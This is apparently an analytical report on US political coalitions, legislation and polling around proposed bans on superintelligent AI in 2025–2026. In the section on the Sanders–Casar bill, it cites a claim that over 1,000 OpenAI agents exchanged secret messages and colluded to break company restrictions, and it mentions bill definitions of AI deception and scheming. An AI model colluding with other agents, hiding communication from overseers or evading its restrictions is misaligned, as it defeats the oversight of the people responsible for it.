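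The principles don't mention racial or sexual bias either. As with Idaho's 2019 bill, leaving the subject out probably made the declaration easier for conservatives to sign. The declaration also omits China, export controls and data centres. Allen told Nguyen that the group quickly agreed AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the declaration covers only weapons of mass destruction.

### The organisations

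The list of organisations published alongside Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey about the principles, includes these groups:

| Type | Organisations |
| --- | --- |
| Unions | American Federation of Teachers, AFL-CIO Tech Institute, SAG-AFTRA (actors and broadcasters) |
| Progressive and left-leaning groups | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, Common Cause, Demand Progress Education Fund, Economic Security Project, Arizona Green Party |
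| Conservative think tank | Institute for Family Studies |
| Magazines popular with religious or conservative readers | The New Atlantis, New Polity |
| Religious bodies | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association, Faith Matters, Buddhism & AI Initiative |
| Parents' and children's groups | Parents RISE!, Blessed Mother Family Foundation, David's Legacy Foundation, Smartphone Free Childhood US |
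| AI campaigners | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode, The Alliance for Secure AI, Humans First |

More of the large organisations came from the left. Of the ten that Hardin names in the press release, five are unions or progressive groups, and only two, the Institute for Family Studies and Johnnie Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders, are on the right. The conservative media hosts Bannon and Glenn Beck signed as individuals, and their outlets, War Room and Blaze Media, are not on the list. Both men can reach millions of people, but unlike a union, they can't commit a membership to anything.

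Several well-known institutions sent people to New Orleans, or at least appear on the event page, but did not sign the declaration. The most important on the right is the Heritage Foundation. Those on the left include the American Civil Liberties Union and the Roosevelt Institute. They may have disagreed with some of the text, or their staff may have lacked the authority to sign for them. The AFL-CIO did not sign either. The Verge, relying on information from FLI, first reported that it had, and later corrected the signatory to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute.

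By the latest count, 313 organisations and 908 individuals have signed the declaration. The number of organisations overstates the coalition's institutional weight, because the list includes a sports photography website and names several groups twice.

### New signatories or the same ones

Six of the ten people named in FLI's headline for the October statement also signed the declaration: Bannon, Beck, Susan Rice, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Branson and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The other four, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry, are not among the prominent names at the top of the declaration's list.

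At least nine of the first twenty individuals on the declaration's list had already signed in October: Bengio, Bannon, Rice, Beck, Branson, Moore, the evangelical leader Walter Kim, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn. The other eleven include Weingarten, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Alan Minsky of Progressive Democrats of America and three parents who campaign on child safety. Two others come from conservative think tanks: Ryan Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies.

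The coalition widened, but unevenly. Its new members were mostly people who lead organisations or campaign against harm to children. Its best-known conservatives were the same four as in October: Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim. If those four lost interest, the coalition would have much less reach on the right, but it would still have the unions on the left even without Rice.

The most surprising new signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who had not signed in October. A leading AI developer has now publicly accepted the spirit of a text that contains a ban, though he may have signed because of the other 32 principles.

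As in October, FLI's release names no serving members of Congress, though one former member, the California Republican Jeff Denham, signed. The closest thing to official Republican support came five days after publication, when FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with it on harm from AI companions. The planned work, training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm, has little to do with superintelligence.

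### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

FLI brought the coalition together in public on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people came, according to *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026). The day before, Axios listed speakers including the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Democratic representative Greg Casar, Weingarten, Kim and the Archbishop of San Francisco.

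By the time of the assembly, recent events had made a call to slow down less of a fringe demand than it had been when the declaration came out. The attack on Hugging Face was still recent. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that on the weekend before the assembly, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay promising to rein in development of the most advanced models, and that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it.

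Sanders asked for the stronger measures. He urged Trump to use his summit with President Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He also planned to introduce a bill in Congress with Casar to ban superintelligence. He welcomed the companies' promises to slow down but considered them only a start.

Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He thought legislation would take too long because the technology was so complicated, and wanted Trump to use executive action instead. He also wanted to deny China chips and access to American technology, which was nearly the opposite of a treaty. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him calling for the United States to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before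 turning to regulation at home. None of these reports quotes him repeating the demand for a ban on superintelligence, though he had by then signed two texts that contain it.

Sanders and Bannon agreed most about the AI companies. Sanders complained that a handful of the richest people in the world were making nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon accused the same people of wanting the public to carry the risk while they kept the profits.

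The disagreement between Sanders and Bannon about China matters more for a ban than it did for the declaration, which avoids the subject. A worldwide prohibition would require China to accept limits. Cutting off its supply of chips could conceivably push it to negotiate, but Bannon presented the cutoff as a quarantine, not as leverage. A senator who followed Bannon could support strict rules at home and still vote against the treaty that Sanders wants.

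### Objections to the coalition

Minsky told Nguyen that he couldn't foresee political opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. Few critics seem to have attacked the declaration itself, and the clearest reservations came from groups that signed it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute warned against conceding that the adoption of AI is inevitable, and asked people to recognise the technology's limitations. FLI, by contrast, mainly fears that AI will become too capable. Project Liberty Institute, which works on how people control their data, thought the provisions on liability and competition needed more detail before they could become policy.

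*Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, an NPR report by Javaid and Huo (2026), described the two men's policy proposals as "far apart". The assembly covered chatbots and suicide, AI's bias against women, and automated weapons as well as superintelligence. That mix reflects what worries voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that research by the Seismic Foundation, which also signed the declaration, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Leicht had warned that groups with other causes might take over a movement like this one. FLI invited such groups in, and so far they have kept the ban in the text, but a legislator could satisfy most of the coalition with a law on children and chatbots that does not address superintelligence.

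Leading Republicans objected to the coalition's goals. The day before the assembly, Trump called existential fears about AI "a hoax" in posts aimed at Anthropic and OpenAI's push to slow down. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson was open to some guardrails but ruled out a moratorium, arguing that "We will lose the race" with China. Neither is reported to have dismissed the idea as Democratic.

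The assembly gave Republicans some material for a partisan attack. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" minutes before Bannon asked Trump to act. Weingarten told Axios that she hoped Democratic politicians would take up AI safety and gain from it in the November elections. Bannon acknowledged that he and Sanders had very different opinions of Trump and said they were trying to rise above partisanship. His plan depended on winning over Trump, who had rejected new federal rules the day before.

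## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, eight days after the assembly in Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Sanders, of Vermont, is an independent who sits with the Democrats. Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing legislators in Congress. FLI had recruited supporters from left and right before publishing its texts, but both sponsors of this bill were from the left, and they unveiled it six weeks before the midterm elections. The bill is the clearest American test of what happens when politicians from one side put a prohibition before a legislature.

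The two had announced their plan on 3 September. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban and said his position did not fit neatly on the usual left-right scale.

### What the bill would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, gave two definitions of superintelligence. A system that met either one would be illegal. The first was an AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second was an AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

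An AI that matches people is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI. The early wording might therefore have outlawed a newly released product. The bill's text seems narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second category is close to MIRI's definition. The first would probably still cover the powerful but perhaps harmless AI that Dean Ball had imagined a year earlier.

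The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A regulator could test for these much more easily than for superintelligence. The approach resembles ControlAI's rules against AIs that escape or improve other AIs.

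The difficulty is that existing AI may already have some of these characteristics. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in November by the libertarian magazine Reason, uses this kind of evidence against the bill. It argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban.

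Reason's objection is strong if the ban on precursors applies as soon as a model shows one of them. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder reading, in which the government would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and order destruction only for superintelligence. But a model that can write persuasively can also deceive, and nobody knows how to remove one ability and keep the other. A strict regulator could therefore use the ban on precursors against most general-purpose models.

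The other main provisions are:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill has no equivalent of FLI's two conditions or ControlAI's twenty years, so only a later Congress could lift the ban, by changing the law.
- **A pause on advanced AI.** Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once. The limit is ten times higher than the one above which MIRI's agreement bans training.
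- **A Department of Artificial Intelligence.** This cabinet-level department, with a board of expert advisers, would monitor the most capable models throughout their development and use.
- **Penalties.** People who break the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term for forcing a company to dissolve.
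- **International agreements.** The new department would have to work with the State Department towards a worldwide ban. The sponsors also mention export controls as a tool.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. Congress would partly control how long the pause lasted, because it would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its head. The Senate could prolong the pause by delaying that confirmation, without voting for an extension.

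Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about the "medical breakthroughs" the technology might bring.

### Two sponsors and no Republicans

Sanders and Casar are the only sponsors named in reports of the bill, and no Republican or other Democrat is known to have joined them. The bill had no number when they unveiled it, and there is no sign of a hearing or vote since. In the Associated Press report on the launch, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

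The act plainly has two of the four partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues found in state legislatures. The participants were two of the best-known progressives in Congress, and the policy tool was a new federal department that could license companies, the kind of regulation Republicans in the researchers' survey liked least. The definition of the problem was less divisive. Sanders talked about Chernobyl and pandemics, and Casar about "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". Sanders also appealed to conservatives by recalling that Ronald Reagan, whom he called an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

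The press release was less carefully worded, with an attack on "AI oligarchs" in its first sentence. Bannon talks about AI companies in much the same way and probably would not have been offended, but few Republican senators talk like that.

### Praise without endorsement

Some of the bill's supporters worked for the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path and called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future". He said he was not speaking for his employer. The chief executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for more government oversight by then, but none is reported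 to have backed the bill. Casar said that some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told reporters that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse the ban and said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month, he had written in the conservative Washington Examiner that Trump and Xi should reach an enforceable deal on AI.

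Steinhauser's answer suggests that counting signatures can overstate support for a ban. His organisation had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but six months later it declined to support the first American bill to ban superintelligence, even though it agreed with "the spirit" of a ban. The declaration's ban is conditional, though, while the bill's is permanent and comes with prison sentences and a new department.

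Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, objected to the ban's permanence. On the day of the announcement, he wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that there was "a lot to like", including the agency, which he had recommended to the Senate in 2023. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but not a permanent ban by one country alone. Adding FLI's conditions to the bill might have met his objection to permanence, but not his objection to one country acting alone.

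### Democratic leaders looked elsewhere

Democratic leaders did not adopt the ban as a party cause. Asked about AI a week before the launch, when the plan was already public, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries pointed to the work of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explains that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had written a bill requiring large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and AI safety campaigners. Ted Lieu, the vice chair of the House Democrats, promoted his own bill on emergency shutdowns.

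Even Ro Khanna, a progressive from California, asked for something milder on the day of the launch. He wanted Trump and Xi to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards". Among possible presidential candidates, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives wanted candidates to go further and saw the ban as a top priority. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said.

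In September 2026, the ban was therefore a proposal of the Democratic Party's left wing, not of the party as a whole. If Republicans react mainly against cues from Democratic leaders, as Merkley and Stecula found on climate change, they had little to react to in this bill.

### Republican leaders rejected any halt

Republican leaders in Congress do not seem to have attacked the bill by name. They talked about AI limits in general on 15 September, twelve days after Sanders and Casar had announced their plan, and their answers ranged from self-regulation to a light federal law:

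- House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposed a moratorium because of China, said that AI companies "can self-police" and could slow down by themselves if they wanted to.
- John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune has said that the country will eventually need at least "light touch" regulation.
- John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, did not expect any solution to reach a vote soon.
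- Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working on Thune's bill and asked whether the parties could agree on one.
- Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, disagreed with Trump's description of AI fears as a hoax. He wanted the industry to write its own rules first, and thought Congress could then put some of them into law.

None of them objected that a halt was a Democratic idea. Johnson's argument about China would apply equally to a ban proposed by Republicans. They may also have ignored this particular bill because it had no chance of passing, and a majority that controls the agenda loses nothing by staying silent. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

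### Trump at the United Nations

Trump was much more combative than the leaders in Congress. In his "hoax" post of 14 September, he called existential fears about AI "no different from RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA" and went on to mention his two impeachments (post linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He did not mention Democrats, but his supporters blame them for those episodes. In another post, he claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

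Trump returned to the subject at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for more oversight and "responsible pacing" of AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Trump replied less than an hour later, saying the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that the people now saying AI would kill everyone were the same ones who had said global warming would.

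Trump also announced that he would call the technology "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. He said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and claimed that the United States was leading China by a lot.

These remarks have most of the features of a partisan cue, and Trump linked AI to climate change, the issue with the best-documented partisan divide. Conservative media repeated the message the same day. RedState published Clark (2026), *Trump*, under a headline that globalists would never control superintelligence, and Fox Business led with the "globalist scheme" in Revell (2026), *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*.

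But Trump aimed the cue at international officials, technology executives and people who worry about the climate, not at Sanders. He was answering Guterres and the wider push for international controls, in the same week that Altman and Amodei were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. A Republican voter would have heard in the speech that limits on AI are a foreign or elite project, which is a different reason to dislike the bill from its being Democratic.

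The speech also failed to unite Republican legislators. About a week later, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri used a hearing on rogue AI to demand that companies be liable for the harm their models cause. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico, says that Democrats praised him and that Republicans remained divided. The ban had no Republican sponsors before the speech, so the speech can't have driven any away. It might have discouraged some from joining later, but the division over milder rules suggests that Republicans who wanted to restrict AI still felt free to say so. The speech's effect on voters is a question for polls, including one on the bill itself.

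Trump's use of "superintelligence" to mean AI in general may matter more in the long run than his insults. If his supporters adopt it, a ban on superintelligence will sound to them like a ban on ChatGPT.

### What Republicans were willing to sponsor

Hawley had offered an alternative a year earlier. On 29 September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists cosponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee. The Tennessee cosponsor is probably Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, because the page places that cosponsor on the Commerce Committee.

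The bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about an advanced AI system before they could deploy it. A new programme in the department would evaluate the systems and use the results to advise Congress. A company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

Hawley and Blumenthal worry about many of the same dangers as Sanders and Casar. Congress.wiki's copy of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines "loss-of-control" scenarios and "scheming behavior", which includes an AI deceiving the people who design or operate it. Sanders and Casar would ban a system for having the capacity to deceive humans, while Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government run compulsory tests for deception and report on it. Hawley's bill shows that a Republican senator can also fear losing control of AI.

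Some supporters of a ban welcomed the weaker bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's personal view, called it "an exciting step" and found only a few small problems. Testing could give Congress the evidence it needs for a stricter law, but it could also let legislators feel that they had dealt with the issue.

Other bills from 2026 show a similar pattern. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would give the secretary of homeland security a fairly strong power to order a company to slow or shut down an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a plan to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves, an ability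 that ControlAI would prohibit outright.

| Bill | Democratic side | Republican side | Main demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar | None | Permanent ban, pause, licences |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Blumenthal | Hawley, probably Blackburn | Disclosure and government testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Nathaniel Moran (Texas) | Emergency shutdown |
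| Frontier Act | Trahan | Obernolte | Published safety plans, limits on state laws |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides | Pat Harrigan (North Carolina) | Monitoring of AI that does AI research |

Every bill in the table with a Republican sponsor lets companies keep developing more capable models unless something goes wrong. The sample is small, and the Republican sponsors chose to work on AI, so they are probably more worried about it than their colleagues.

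A bill with sponsors from both parties also stalled. Solender reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on their bill in September 2026, almost a year after introducing it. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", a position at odds with Johnson's preference for self-regulation. The House left for a six-week recess without acting on AI.

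### Hawley's moratorium after the midterms

The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. AI data centres had become a major campaign issue because of their effects on electricity bills, water and noise. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that candidates featured them in television advertisements worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis which found that the legislators who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. This does not prove that they lost because of data centres, since the swing to the Democrats could explain much of the pattern if most of them were Republicans.

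Within days, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass laws before they lost their majority in January, and his proposals included a nationwide moratorium on data centres. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) defines the term as a temporary legal pause on building, approving or expanding them. The conservative site Townhall covered the call as news in Bolt's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

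This was a surprising demand from a Republican, because Sanders's Senate bill of March and Ocasio-Cortez's House version already called for the same kind of halt. Leicht had expected their effort to fail and to sour the politics of AI. Neither bill had passed by November, but a leading Republican had taken up their main demand.

The motives differ, however. The official title of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) ties the halt to AI safety, since construction could resume only after Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Hawley's earlier work on data centres was about household costs. In February he and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would make data centres supply their own power so that other customers would not pay for it. A moratorium would slow the growth of computing power and so might delay superintelligence, but companies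 could keep training models in existing data centres. A senator could also vote for it for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

Hawley may not have many allies in his party. Newsweek suggested Roger Marshall of Kansas as one, who had said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Jon Husted of Ohio wanted technology companies to pay for their own power, under a bill that Trump said he would have signed. Neither senator has called for a national halt. Two days after the vote, *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) examined the public positions of 393 winning candidates for Congress. It found that 23% of the Democrats and 3% of the Republicans supported bans or moratoriums on data centres at some level of government. The winning Republicans were thus very unlikely to have campaigned on Hawley's position.

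The demand was spreading among Democrats. Leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium on 17 November, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Their call could help Hawley by giving him partners for a bill, but it could also hurt him by making the moratorium look more like a Democratic policy, which is usually how an issue begins to divide by party.

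### The limits of Republican support

Republicans in office have supported a wider range of restrictions than one would expect from Trump's speeches. Johnson accepts voluntary rules, and Thune accepts a light federal law. A smaller group wants compulsory testing, emergency shutdown powers or liability for harm. Only Hawley in this group has called for a national halt to construction, and he did so after voters had punished his party in an election. No Republican in Congress is known to support a ban on superintelligence.

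The reasons for that gap are hard to separate. Republicans may have stayed away from the Sanders–Casar bill because of its sponsors, because of the new department and prison sentences, or because they believe China would not stop. A conditional ban with Hawley as its lead sponsor would better test which reason matters most, but nobody has introduced one. His moratorium suggests that Republicans can support a proposal connected with Sanders when they think it will win votes. Voters complained about their electricity bills in November, though, and there is much less evidence that fear of superintelligence decided any races.

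From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers and can choose which AI bills get hearings. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029. Sanders and Casar will also have to persuade Democratic leaders, who spent September promoting other bills.

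## What opinion polls show about party support for a ban

Republican voters are more open to a ban on superintelligence than their party's members of Congress, and most Republican voters supported one in a September 2026 poll. But support depends heavily on how the question is asked. Majorities in both parties favour a ban when pollsters ask about it alone or compare it with having no rules, but most voters in both parties choose mandatory safety standards when pollsters offer those as the alternative.

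### FLI's poll of October 2025

FLI released a poll alongside its statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

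Transformer reports that 30% were against ever developing such AI and 34% would allow it only once its safety and controllability had been confirmed, a combined 64%. Another 16% would let development go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

The restrictive answers are close to FLI's statement, but they don't mention a law. Someone can think that companies shouldn't build superhuman AI and still not want the government to make building it a crime. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also describes the 64% as wanting "scientific agreement" on safety, but Bryson Gillette's own description of the answer doesn't include that condition.

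Max Tegmark stretched the results further. In the press release, Hardin quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it also covers people with no clear view and the roughly 11% who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business.

Bryson Gillette's report breaks the result down by party only indirectly, by profiling the people who gave each kind of answer. The 64% were ideologically similar to adults as a whole. The 16% who would let development go ahead leaned Republican, with 47% of them Republicans. Those Republicans were about 7.5% of all adults, so if Republicans made up 40% of the sample, roughly one Republican in five would have let companies proceed. The remaining Republicans did not all favour restrictions, because some gave ambiguous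 answers.

The survey also asked about several policies one at a time. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both, although they are different policies. Heavy regulation was the most popular approach among both Democrats and Republicans. The pause was not in the top three for either party.

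### The poll on the Sanders–Casar proposal

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so respondents who supported only one had to give a single answer for both. Common Dreams does not quote the exact wording, so it is unclear whether respondents knew that two progressives had proposed the plan or that offenders could go to prison. Either detail might have reduced Republican support.

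Data for Progress published the poll on 9 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar announced their plan and two weeks before they unveiled the bill. Trump had not yet called existential fears about AI a hoax or attacked a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations. The poll is good evidence that many Republican voters were open to a ban at the start of September, but it can't show whether they still were at the end of the month.

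### When voters can choose standards instead

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours AI regulation, took a different approach in June 2026. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels on 10 and 11 June and used forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between policies. They could also answer "not sure". AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) contains the wording of the three options:

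- **No regulation.** AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models".
- **Mandatory standards.** Companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from "being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control".
- **A ban.** Building AI systems more powerful than existing ones "would be made illegal for the time being". Companies could build them only after further research had proved them safe.

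AIPI put these options to voters in pairs:

| Choice | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 74% to 8% | 77% to 9% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 60% to 17% | 56% to 24% |
| Standards or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 66% to 19% | 69% to 18% |

The parties differed most on the choice between a ban and no regulation. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban, though more than twice as many Republicans chose the ban as chose no regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible" and describes an 11-point gap over export controls as the widest in the study, but its own crosstabs show the 17-point gap over a ban.

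A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet they were optimistic about scientific advances. These views are a bigger obstacle to a ban on everything more powerful than today's AI than to a ban on superintelligence alone, under which other AI development could continue.

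### How both kinds of result can be true

A voter can support a ban in one poll and reject it in another without contradicting herself. Suppose she likes mandatory standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. If a poll asks her to choose between the standards and the ban, she will choose the standards. If it describes only the ban, she may well support it, because she is comparing it with the few rules that exist today.

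AIPI's figures suggest that many voters think this way. Support for the ban is 63% when the alternative is no regulation, but 21% when the alternative is standards. If everyone who preferred the ban to standards also preferred it to no regulation, two-thirds of the ban's supporters dropped it when offered standards. Some of them may have answered "not sure", as 13% of all respondents did, so the share who preferred standards is between 46% and 67%. The drop is similar in both parties, from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans.

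AIPI found the same effect with data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose a ban, but only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

In the same survey, 82% of respondents, including 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, agreed that companies should refrain from building AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them". This is close to a conditional prohibition. Yet 66% of the same sample preferred standards to a ban, so at least 48% gave both answers.

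One reason is that people easily agree with a sensible-sounding statement when nobody mentions the drawbacks. Another is that AIPI's ban was much broader than a ban on superintelligence, since it would have stopped every model more powerful than those of June 2026, including ones far short of superintelligence. The standards were supposed to keep AI from evading human control, so a respondent who feared losing control could choose them without giving up better AI.

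The forced choice therefore probably understates support for a narrow ban. Questions that ask only about a ban probably overstate how many people would pick it from a list of options. A fairer test would ask voters to choose between mandatory standards and a ban limited to superintelligence, but none of these surveys did.

Congress also has several options. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill to require government testing is closer to the standards that voters preferred than to the Sanders–Casar ban. A Republican senator who supports testing and opposes a ban agrees with most Republican voters in AIPI's survey, even if most of those voters would prefer a ban to no action.

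### Is a nine-point gap larger than sampling error?

In the Data for Progress poll, Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to support the ban. A gap of that size can appear by chance, because each party's figure comes from only a few hundred people.

AIPI's survey shows how to check, since it lists the number of respondents in each party. It contains a nine-point gap of its own: 61% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, against 52% of Republicans. The question had answers from 361 Democrats and 339 Republicans. For two simple random samples, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

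1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 361 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 339) ≈ 0.073

The nine-point gap could be due to chance. It exceeds the 7.3-point margin, but that margin doesn't account for weighting. AIPI weighted its sample, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the total matched the electorate, which makes estimates less precise. AIPI's margin for the whole sample of 1,007 people is 4.2 points, about 1.36 times the 3.1 points given by the simple formula. Multiplying 7.3 by the same ratio gives a margin of about 10 points, which is larger than the gap.

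The same method gives a margin of error of about 9.5 points for the choice between a ban and no regulation. The 17-point gap between the parties is well above that, so Democrats were almost certainly keener on a ban than Republicans. For the choice between a ban and standards, the gap is 8 points and the margin is 8.3, so the difference is uncertain.

Estimating the margin of error for the Data for Progress poll requires assuming that its sample had the same party mix as AIPI's and lost as much precision to weighting. The margin on the gap between the parties would then be about 8.3 points, just under the nine-point gap the poll found. The Republican majority for the ban looks more secure. Its margin would be about 6 points, which puts Republican support between about 57% and 69%.

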